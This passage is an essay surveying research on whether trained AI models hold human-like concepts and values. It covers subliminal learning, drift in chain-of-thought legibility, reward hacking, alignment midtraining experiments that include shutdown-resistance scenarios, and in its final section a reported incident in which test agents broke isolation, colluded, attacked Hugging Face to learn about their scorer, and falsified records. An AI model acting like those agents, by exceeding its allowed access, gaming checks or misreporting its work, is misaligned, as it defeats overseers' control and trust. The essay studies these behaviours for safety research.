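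A verdict can indicate that an attempt worked, but it carries too little information to specify a new concept. The model also generates the attempts itself, so training mostly strengthens things it already does occasionally. In Byrnes's made-up example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from one in 10¹⁰⁰ to one in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. The first improvement is 322 bits and the second about 10. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly describes the training of reasoning models as unlocking a capability that pretrained models had.

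Several readers objected to the comparison. One pointed out that some bits matter far more than others. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for has no bearing on alignment, but a model's goals and general way of reasoning do, and they might take very little information to describe. A complete reinforcement learning program, for example, fits into 500 lines of code. Another reader doubted that little information means little change to the network. Training raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, so a single bit can change many parameters.

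A third asked why companies would spend so much on such an inefficient method. Byrnes replied that companies highly value the small change it produces and know no cheaper way to get it. This seems right, but accepting it means accepting part of the first objection. A small change can matter a lot, and we can't tell from the number of bits whether it affects something trivial or the model's goals.

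Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Byrnes cites experiments by Yue and others (2025) in which the original models, given up to about 1,000 tries, could generally solve the same problems as their reinforcement-trained versions. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and others, 2025) reported problems that the original model never solved. Byrnes suggests that even this may not require a new ability. If a solution takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Training that raises each step to 95% would bring the success rate to 36%, even though the original model could already take every step. Byrnes warns that these experiments used older models that were well behind the best of their time.

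In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues studied the question with chess, where they could control every stage of training. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them to imitate synthetic examples of reasoning, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, they could predict a model's final performance well from its pretraining loss. Models that had seen more human games also improved faster, and a model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern.

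That supports Byrnes's view that reinforcement learning builds on imitation. The puzzle results were more mixed. Reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before. A chess player picks from a short list of legal moves, though, so choosing a different one may or may not involve a new concept. To find out, researchers would have to compare what happens inside the network before and after reinforcement learning.

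### Less human-like behaviour

Post-training makes models worse at predicting how people behave. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It covers 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses, on tasks including gambles, economic games, moral dilemmas, memory tests and judgements about words. The researchers gave each model a transcript and measured how probable it rated what the participant did next.

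They tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version did. They report the gap as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. It averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. By the usual convention even 0.2 is small, so the gap is consistent but slight. It may be growing, though. For instruction-following models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

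Binz and colleagues compared base models with finished ones, so they can't say which stage of post-training is responsible for the gap. A reasoning model has usually also learned from chosen answers and ratings, so its larger gap isn't necessarily due to verifiable rewards. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the biases and rules of thumb that base models pick up from people. They ruled out the simpler explanation that post-trained models are just overconfident, because overconfidence alone wouldn't make the models' top guesses match people's choices less often, as they did.

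Post-training can also have the opposite effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on study participants' responses, predicted people's behaviour better even on new tasks, with an average improvement of 0.28. So the effect depends on what post-training rewards.

The study measures behaviour, which can change without any change in concepts. In one task, people had to decide whether strings of letters were English words, and one participant rejected "seaplane". A model that has learned to answer correctly will assign that response a low probability, but it may still have the human concept of a seaplane. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that models think as people do than against the idea that they have human concepts.

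### Reasoning that stops reading like English

A verifiable reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads, so one might expect the reasoning to drift away from ordinary language, and there are several documented cases of this. DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5, the model's reasoning included the fragment "Ear illusions" shortly before an ordinary remark about the final code. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

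OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The non-Latin words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and they were more common when the model got stuck in repetitive loops.

Most reasoning was still readable, but models differed a lot. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) evaluated 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving coherent answers. The Claude models' reasoning was notably more readable. Byrnes takes this readability as evidence that imitation still dominates, because reasoning shaped mainly by reward might look like random tokens. A reader replied that a model could write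 familiar words while computing with unfamiliar concepts, much as a mathematician's notes leave out the hunches behind them.

It is unclear whether the strange passages do anything useful. Jose found that removing them made the models considerably worse, which suggests that the models rely on them. But the commenter who quoted o3 doubts that its phrase is an efficient code, since repeating "disclaim" would have little point. The commenter thinks the wording drifted because nothing kept it stable. Some of what looks like private shorthand may come from human shorthand in the training text.

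Sullivan and Koller define drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people would write in response to a problem and what the model writes:

LD(π) = average over x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

where P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers. They prove that this can grow without limit while the reward stays the same or rises. Imitating a fixed set of texts does limit it, because the model has to stay close to those texts. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may cost performance.

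That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof, because the measure of drift also rises when a model becomes more confident. Suppose people answer a sum correctly with "16" nine times out of ten and wrongly with "17" otherwise. A model that gives "17" a probability of one in a million has a divergence of about 1.5 bits. At one in a trillion, the divergence is about 3.5 bits, even if the model explains its answer in plain English. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a right answer after human-like reasoning would mean that the words had changed their meaning. But a model could also write correct reasoning that people understand and wouldn't have thought of. DeepSeek provides better evidence of a trade-off between readability and performance, since a penalty for mixing languages made R1-Zero's reasoning more readable and its results worse.

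Their experiment tested when drift happens. They trained three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on school mathematics, either by imitating written solutions or by rewarding correct answers. They then gave other models the beginning of each solution, without the question, and had them guess where it was heading. Reward-trained solutions were harder to follow when Llama or Gemma wrote them, even after matching for accuracy, but not when Qwen did. Before this training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. The other two had more to learn, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour.

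Separate runs of the same Llama or Gemma model also drifted in different directions. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. In one example, text that was otherwise easy to read confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that coherent reasoning can also skip steps that only a stronger model could fill in, which a count of strange words would miss. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded from indirect measures that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models get more capable.

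### Text written by other models

In *distillation*, a *student* model learns to imitate the outputs of a *teacher* model. The loss is still H(p) + KL(p‖q), but p is now the teacher's distribution instead of people's. The student learns human meaning through the teacher, along with anything else the teacher learned. If the teacher has learned the link between marsh winds and fever, the student can learn it from the teacher's text even if neither model ever states it.

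In 2025, Alex Cloud and others reported something stranger, which they called *subliminal learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. It works like this:

1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
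3. They throw out every continuation that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining continuations, without the instruction about owls.
5. They ask this student about its favourite animal.
6. They compare it with a second student that learned from the numbers of a model with no such instruction.

In many cases, the first student named the teacher's animal more often than the comparison student did. The effect was larger for some politicians. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the comparison student. Yet a simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.50.

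### How numbers can carry a preference

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this is possible. The model's liking for owls is a, and the numbers it writes depend on the score 2a + b. Both parameters start at 0. Making the teacher love owls raises its a to 1, which raises its score to 2. The student starts from the same parameters and is trained only to match that score. Ordinary training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the score, so the student's a rises twice as fast as its b. It ends at a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, which gives the required score of 2 and means the student now likes owls too.

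Cloud and others proved a more general result. Let δ be the change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's first small step is proportional to JᵀJδ. How far that step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

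δ · (JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|²

which is never negative. The prompts can be about anything. But the result requires the student and the teacher to start from the same parameters. In a different network, the number score might depend on parameters that have nothing to do with owls, and the same training would leave its liking for owls at 0.

This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that data transmit only what a human could read in them. Anyone could extract the marsh rule, a fact about the world, from the logs with enough work, but a person could study these numbers for years and find nothing about owls. Training on the same numbers can give one network a preference for owls and have no such effect on another, so their effect depends on the network being trained.

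The preference is easy to name, so the experiment isn't evidence of alien concepts. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mostly uses a concept it already has. They found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns nearly the same shift. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated almost all of the effect. The preference also failed to transfer for animals where the shift didn't change the original model's preferences. Students even learned random shifts with no recognisable meaning.

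### Replications and limits

Subliminal learning occurs, but not reliably. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in the model Ministral 8B, and a weaker effect when the teacher wrote chess moves than when it wrote numbers. Some students became less likely to name the animal the teacher preferred. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), preferences also passed between models that handle images, but the effect again depended on the model and the task.

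Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) call the effect fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training, but in only 12.9% without it.

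Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get the effect with full fine-tuning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, they also show that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, although it helps enormously when students learn from numbers. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student:

| Teacher and student | Share of students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
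| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 percentage points |

The largest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability. Part of the signal was just how often the teacher began with each number. When Tang and colleagues substituted random numbers that matched the teacher's only in those frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference. A person could count the frequencies but would have no reason to connect them with an animal.

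Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student that learned from a teacher's answers to general instructions reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, compared with 26.6% for a student that learned from the untrained model's answers. A student built on a different base model barely improved.

The starting point matters less if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of just its text. With this method, Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and removing the names greatly reduced the effect in the cases they tested, so much of the signal had a readable meaning. Hidden transfer is mainly a risk when a model learns from closely related models, such as earlier versions of itself. No person shares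 a starting point with a network, so the proof gives no reason to expect people's preferences to pass to a model in this way through the text they write.

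## Does the leakage matter for alignment?

A model can learn a great deal that nobody has stated and still do what people want. Most captains, for example, would be glad to have a model on board that could predict fevers from the wind. Whether leakage matters therefore depends on how a leaked concept could lead to harm. This could happen in at least three ways, each under different conditions.

### Three routes to harm

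The model may learn things that its overseers can't check. Suppose an AI system that inspects dams has learned from decades of maintenance logs that a certain combination of seepage readings, which no engineer has noticed, comes before a collapse. When the system reports that a dam is sound, the engineers can examine the concrete, but they can't tell whether the report leaves out the readings that matter. This causes harm only if the engineers have no other way to find out in time and the system tends to leave such findings out, perhaps because training rewarded reports that let work go ahead. If the system reports the findings, the leakage is a benefit, because the engineers get a warning of a collapse that nobody else could foresee.

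A leaked concept can also stand in for a human one in training and then stop matching it on new kinds of cases. Suppose a charity trains a model on its caseworkers' past decisions to pick out the applicants in greatest need. The model learns a pattern of phrasing that goes with hardship and that nobody has ever described. A year later, most applicants have a chatbot write their letters, so the pattern disappears and the model starts turning down people who can't pay their rent. This happens only if the stand-in fits nearly all the training cases, the world changes in a way that separates it from real need, and the charity misses the change. It can happen without leakage, because a stand-in can be a familiar concept, as colour was for ripeness, but leakage adds stand-ins that no tester would think to check.

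Strong optimisation can cause harm even if the world stays the same, by finding cases where the model's concept differs from the human one. Suppose an AI plans bus timetables, and its notion of a good timetable matches the passengers' for all but one in a million possible timetables. Those exceptions are terrible, but the AI scores them above every sensible timetable. Someone who compares ten timetables at random has a 0.001% chance of finding a terrible one. A system that compares ten million has a 99.995% chance, and will choose a terrible one if it finds it, because it scores highest. The harm requires errors that raise the score, a search wide enough to find them, and nobody to veto the result.

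### Reasons to think leakage matters little

Extra concepts do no harm if the human ones stay easy to express. The imaginary network has 600 human concepts and 40,000 nonhuman ones. If all concepts are equally easy to pick out, it takes 9.2 bits to specify one of 600 and 15.3 bits to specify one of 40,600. The nonhuman concepts add only about six bits, which a few well-chosen examples could supply. The problem would be much worse if each human concept had a very long description in the model's own terms, but the work on neurons suggests that many everyday concepts in current models don't have such long descriptions.

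The examples do have to be well chosen, though, since no number of golden, sweet-smelling mangoes could separate colour from smell.

A second argument, that leaked knowledge mostly concerns physical things and not values, relies on a poor sample. Researchers picked many of the known examples, such as the electronic properties of materials, the order of the months and the longitude of towns, because they could check the answers. Much of what leaks is about people, because people write the text and give the ratings. Word statistics can reveal a writer's emotions, and reward models learn that raters prefer long answers. Knowledge of what wins approval is probably the most dangerous kind, because it can help a system get a good rating for bad work.

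People also have private representations and still cooperate. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one reader asked whether two random people would have the same problem with each other, since their brains differ and each attaches slightly different concepts to words like "be helpful". Another replied that people share roughly the same brain architecture, so their concepts should differ less. The first reader took this to mean that the difference is a matter of degree, and asked for evidence that the gap between people and AI systems is large enough to cause serious problems. Counting leaked concepts wouldn't answer that question, which is a fair one.

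But human cooperation depends on more than similar concepts. A landlord and a tenant with different ideas of "clean" can inspect the flat together, argue about it and go to court. These remedies may not work when one person is far more powerful than the other, as in the reader's question. So the comparison with people is reassuring mainly about systems that people can still correct.

### Yudkowsky's graded view

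In his 2024 comment, Yudkowsky in effect ranks concepts by how closely he expects an AI's version to match the human one. He expects the best match for concepts about the natural world, such as electrons, and the worst for concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works, which he thinks include human values and corrigibility. He puts actions and *affordances*, meaning what one can do with a thing, in between. For example, "climbable" covers different things for a person and a goat, and a system that acts only by running programs may not need the concept at all.

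Another commenter says values count as reflective because many of people's deepest goals concern their own experiences, such as being happy or free from pain, and because people usually want some control over their own future. By contrast, a robot that only minimises the amount of blue in the universe hardly needs to consider itself, except to check whether it is blue.

If Yudkowsky is right, it is not very comforting that leaked knowledge is mostly physical, because human and machine concepts would match best in physics and worst in the area that matters most for alignment. Even without leakage, they could differ in that area because the machine works differently from a person.

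There is a little evidence for this in current models. LLaMA3-70B matched people worst on colour, and where people draw the line between two colours depends on the human eye as well as on light. But text contains little information about colour, which would explain the result equally well. Yudkowsky's prediction is about advanced AI, so these tests of current models can't confirm or refute it.

The best objection is that an outsider can learn a concept even if it depends on somebody's inner workings. A zookeeper can learn what frightens a giraffe without sharing its fears. One commenter argued that a person could in principle learn to predict the ethics of intelligent aliens without using any of the mental processes that people use to reflect on themselves.

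Another commenter went further and expected that a system for predicting people would represent their values fairly explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. These could include values that people haven't managed to put into words. Someone who knows the right answer to a mathematics problem is better at predicting students' mistakes, and similarly, a model that represents what a writer is trying to say is better at predicting the failed attempts. In that case, leakage would help alignment, because it would give the model a clearer picture of human values than anyone has written down.

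### Would the match survive optimisation?

Zack Davis has a different worry, which applies even if models learn human values well. In *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Davis says it is good news that language models seem to act on a nuanced understanding of human values, but doubts that this understanding matches human values precisely enough to be "robust to optimization". Claude and its users may agree about what is good in the world as it is, but that gives little assurance that people will like the results if a future Claude searches hard for improvements that seem good to Claude.

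Davis's reason is that even when two things usually go together, the most extreme case of one is often not the most extreme case of the other. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the tallest person in the world is unlikely to be the best player.

How much this matters depends on the kind of errors the model makes. Suppose its scores for plans and the plans' true values both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.9. The highest-scoring plan out of a million would score about 4.9 standard deviations above average and have an expected true value about 4.4 above, so it would still be excellent. A catastrophe requires errors more like those in the bus timetables, where a few terrible options score above all the good ones. The overoptimisation experiments showed that the errors of learned reward models can get worse as optimisation against them increases. But they tested imitations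 of a rater, not a capable model's own notion of what is good.

Davis also presents the case against this worry. Human preferences may fail as a target for a powerful search too, since the search could find plans that only look good to people. If so, the problem is the search, and putting a person in charge wouldn't solve it. Developers have trained models on ratings from other models and sometimes got better results than with human ratings. That would be surprising if the models' grasp of a good answer were only superficial.

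A model might even represent human morality better than most individuals do. Davis imagines that a correct description of morality takes 100 bits and that each person has a 10% chance of getting any one bit wrong. On average, people would get 90 bits right, and only about one in 38,000 would get them all. But because different people make different mistakes, a model that learned the consensus could get nearly everything right. This works only if the mistakes are independent. If most raters overlook padding, or most writers of a period accept slavery, the consensus will be wrong too.

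Davis still concludes that Anthropic should put more emphasis on corrigibility, because people who hand over control to an AI can't take it back.

### Knowing a concept and pursuing it

So far, the question has been whether a model has the right concepts, but an agent can understand something perfectly without caring about it. A forger, for example, needs to know what makes a painting look genuine, and uses that knowledge to sell fakes.

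The same is true of a predictor with an excellent model of human values. The commenter who expected such models to exist saw little reason to think they would, by default, relate to the AI's own values in a way people would like.

Yudkowsky raises this as a separate concern in his 2024 comment. He doubts that machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if that direction has a reasonably short translation into the AI's ontology. He guesses that he and Wentworth disagree more about this than about alien concepts. Wentworth replies that they probably don't disagree much about it, since he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either. One of his hopes is to find the part of a network that searches for ways to reach a goal and aim that part directly at a suitable concept. That plan needs human concepts to exist in the network, but it doesn't rely on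 training to make the network pursue them.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed how easily knowing and pursuing can separate. They studied *midtraining*, extra training on documents between pretraining and post-training. In their main experiment, a model chose which of several ships to send on a trading run. It worked like this:

1. The model read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when this costs money.
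2. The researchers fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the pursuit of profit favoured the same ship.
3. They tested it on decisions where the two favoured different ships.

The model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 2% of the fine-tuning decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter, and the model trained on this mixture followed it only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation, the two models knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it at roughly the same rate.

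The charter also lost influence when the researchers trained another model by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In its written reasoning, this model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the more profitable ship anyway.

This experiment involves no leaked or alien concepts. The model understood both charters and profits, which are familiar concepts, but the training decisions left open which one it should follow. Removing every nonhuman concept from a network would therefore not change this problem. But solving the problem completely would make leakage much less dangerous, because a system that really aimed to keep people informed would report whatever it had learned.

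### Relying on human-like characters

One proposal for getting a model to pursue human values is to use the characters it learns from text. According to the *persona selection model*, post-training mostly selects and adjusts one of the many characters that a pretrained network can simulate. If that character is decent in a recognisably human way, it should come with a whole set of human concepts and values. Nonhuman concepts elsewhere in the network might then do little harm, much as an actor can know about car engines without this affecting how they play a doctor.

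The analogy also suggests a weakness. One commenter on Wentworth's post noted that a good actor can play a murderer without any urge to kill, so an AI could act kindly with only a rough model of kindness. Another accepted this but pointed out that an actor who plays Abraham Lincoln on a film set behaves quite differently at home or when the police detain him.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects the character a model adopts. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and changed only the material about AI. Some models got extra documents, written by other language models, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the text. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, such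 as whether to accept or resist being shut down. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios covered by the extra documents | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

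Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, and it also helped on scenarios that the extra documents hadn't covered. The effect persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. This supports the idea that models learn from text what sort of character an AI assistant is, in terms that people can read and edit. But the models were small, the scenarios were single questions with two options, and post-training included no reinforcement learning.

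It also matters when the character first appears in the training data. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short first-person comments on moral questions to about 10% of pretraining documents. The comments followed a written set of values. Models trained on them from the start made safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas than models trained on them only near the end. The advantage was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion, which was also trained on five times as much text. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, had found that documents added late gave most of the benefit, but the two methods differ in several ways.

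OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test closer to how companies train their products. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then used reinforcement learning to train it on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and programming. Documents about good behaviour still improved its answers to Tice and colleagues' questions, but less than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, documents about bad behaviour usually helped about as much as documents about good behaviour. When the model acted as an agent, neither kind made a clear difference on average. The researchers suggest that both kinds may simply have made the topic of alignment more salient to the model. If that is right, the documents did more to teach the model about good behaviour than to give it a good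 character.

Other results are similarly mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on documents about its intended values can change which values it adopts from the same fine-tuning, and can substantially reduce bad behaviour by agents. But Baines and colleagues found that such documents work poorly for rules not demonstrated during fine-tuning. For two such rules in the ships' charter, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

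Documents also seem to give little protection against *emergent misalignment*, where training a model to do one kind of bad thing makes it behave badly more generally. Researchers in this area often study *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour didn't stop it from having this wider effect. Tice and colleagues also had no success against emergent misalignment.

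But reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken a good character. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the improvement persisted when people or programs tried to undermine it. So the outcome depends heavily on what the training rewards, and text about good characters seems to work best when later training rewards the same behaviour.

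### Can a human-like character become superintelligent?

Some critics accept that all this might work for present systems but argue that it will fail for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Pretraining text includes no real examples of one, only fictional ones written by people, from which a model learns how people imagine a superintelligence.

According to this argument, to become superintelligent the model must form concepts that none of its human examples had. Its character must also determine what it values when it faces choices that no person has imagined. People who became much more intelligent would have to extend their values too, but they would do it through human experience and reflection. The model would do it through whatever training made it more capable, such as millions of rewarded programming problems. Even if the two start from the same values, there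 is no particular reason to expect the same result.

This is a version of the off-distribution problem in which the unfamiliar cases come from the model's growth rather than from a change in the world. It would apply even to a model that began with perfectly human concepts.

One reply is that a character can become more capable without changing what it cares about. Compassion, for example, is possible at very different levels of intelligence, and practice at mathematics might improve a model's reasoning without giving it new goals. Another reply is that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no examples to follow, so the argument would count against many kinds of human enhancement too. This is true, but it doesn't make the AI safer.

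A more practical reply is that the character may not have to go that far. Pretraining text contains many examples of competent, conscientious researchers, and developers could use AI systems with that kind of character to work out how to align more powerful ones. But those systems would still have to solve the alignment problem, and people would need some way to check their solution.

None of the experiments above tested this argument, because none used a superintelligent model. Reinforcement learning might change a model's character even though it supplies limited information, since the ships experiment shows that a few examples can change which goal a model follows. Joe Carlsmith, who helped to write Claude's constitution, gives a further reason to prefer familiar characters. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he says he thinks it will be harder to ensure that an AI's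 motives generalise safely if they are less human-like.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

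The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of text. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

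They were mainly hoping to find information on Hugging Face about how their work would be scored, rather than to steal answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the secret string for any task, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't actually using such a scorer, so they could have got full marks by submitting the strings.

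The investigators had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer or getting access to its code for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Some also wanted to help the other agents, and a few risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that the agents pressured each other into such sacrifices "in a very human way".

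People can easily understand all these motives. A student who suspects that an exam is impossible might also try to find out how the examiner marks it. The agents also understood the relevant rules, and often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

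The case therefore fits the distinction between knowing what developers want and pursuing it much better than it fits an explanation based on alien concepts. The agents knew what the developers wanted, but many pursued a passing score instead. A legitimate solution to a solvable task satisfies the developers and also passes, but when the task is impossible, only cheating can produce a pass. Hundreds of agents searching for days found ways to cheat that a single agent would probably have missed. So two of the routes to harm, a strong search and a goal that matches the intended one except in unusual cases, can arise even when the agents' concepts are entirely familiar.

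It is also some evidence against relying on a human-like character alone. The agents had recognisable loyalties and scruples, but their loyalty to each other helped the attack, and their scruples rarely prevented anything.

### What such cases can tell us

The attack shows that AI agents can do serious damage for reasons that people understand. A more capable system with the same motives could presumably do more. Preventing such damage doesn't require settling the debate about alien concepts first.

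The attack tells us much less about whether more capable systems will have motives that people can't understand. Wijk and colleagues warn that they didn't have time to check the classification of motives closely, and that the AI systems doing the analysis made mistakes. Those systems also described what they found in ordinary English, so a motive without an English name could easily have been given the nearest familiar label. The written reasoning may leave out part of what happened inside the network. The investigation also didn't cover how training produced the behaviour.

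The number of agents is also misleading. They were mostly copies of one model, took the same test and read each other's messages, so they are closer to a single case than to 100 independent ones. If 100 independent cases had all involved familiar motives, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such cases involve anything else, but we can't conclude that from these agents.

The case also isn't a random one. Investigators could study the attack because it was large and the agents left more than 70,000 messages and files behind. The agents put a lot of effort into fooling the scorer, and some falsified parts of their own records, but they rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people. Cotra warns that later groups of agents could hide their actions better, and isn't sure that people will get another warning this clear before it is too late. If later agents do hide better, the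 incidents people discover will increasingly be those whose motives were easy to see.
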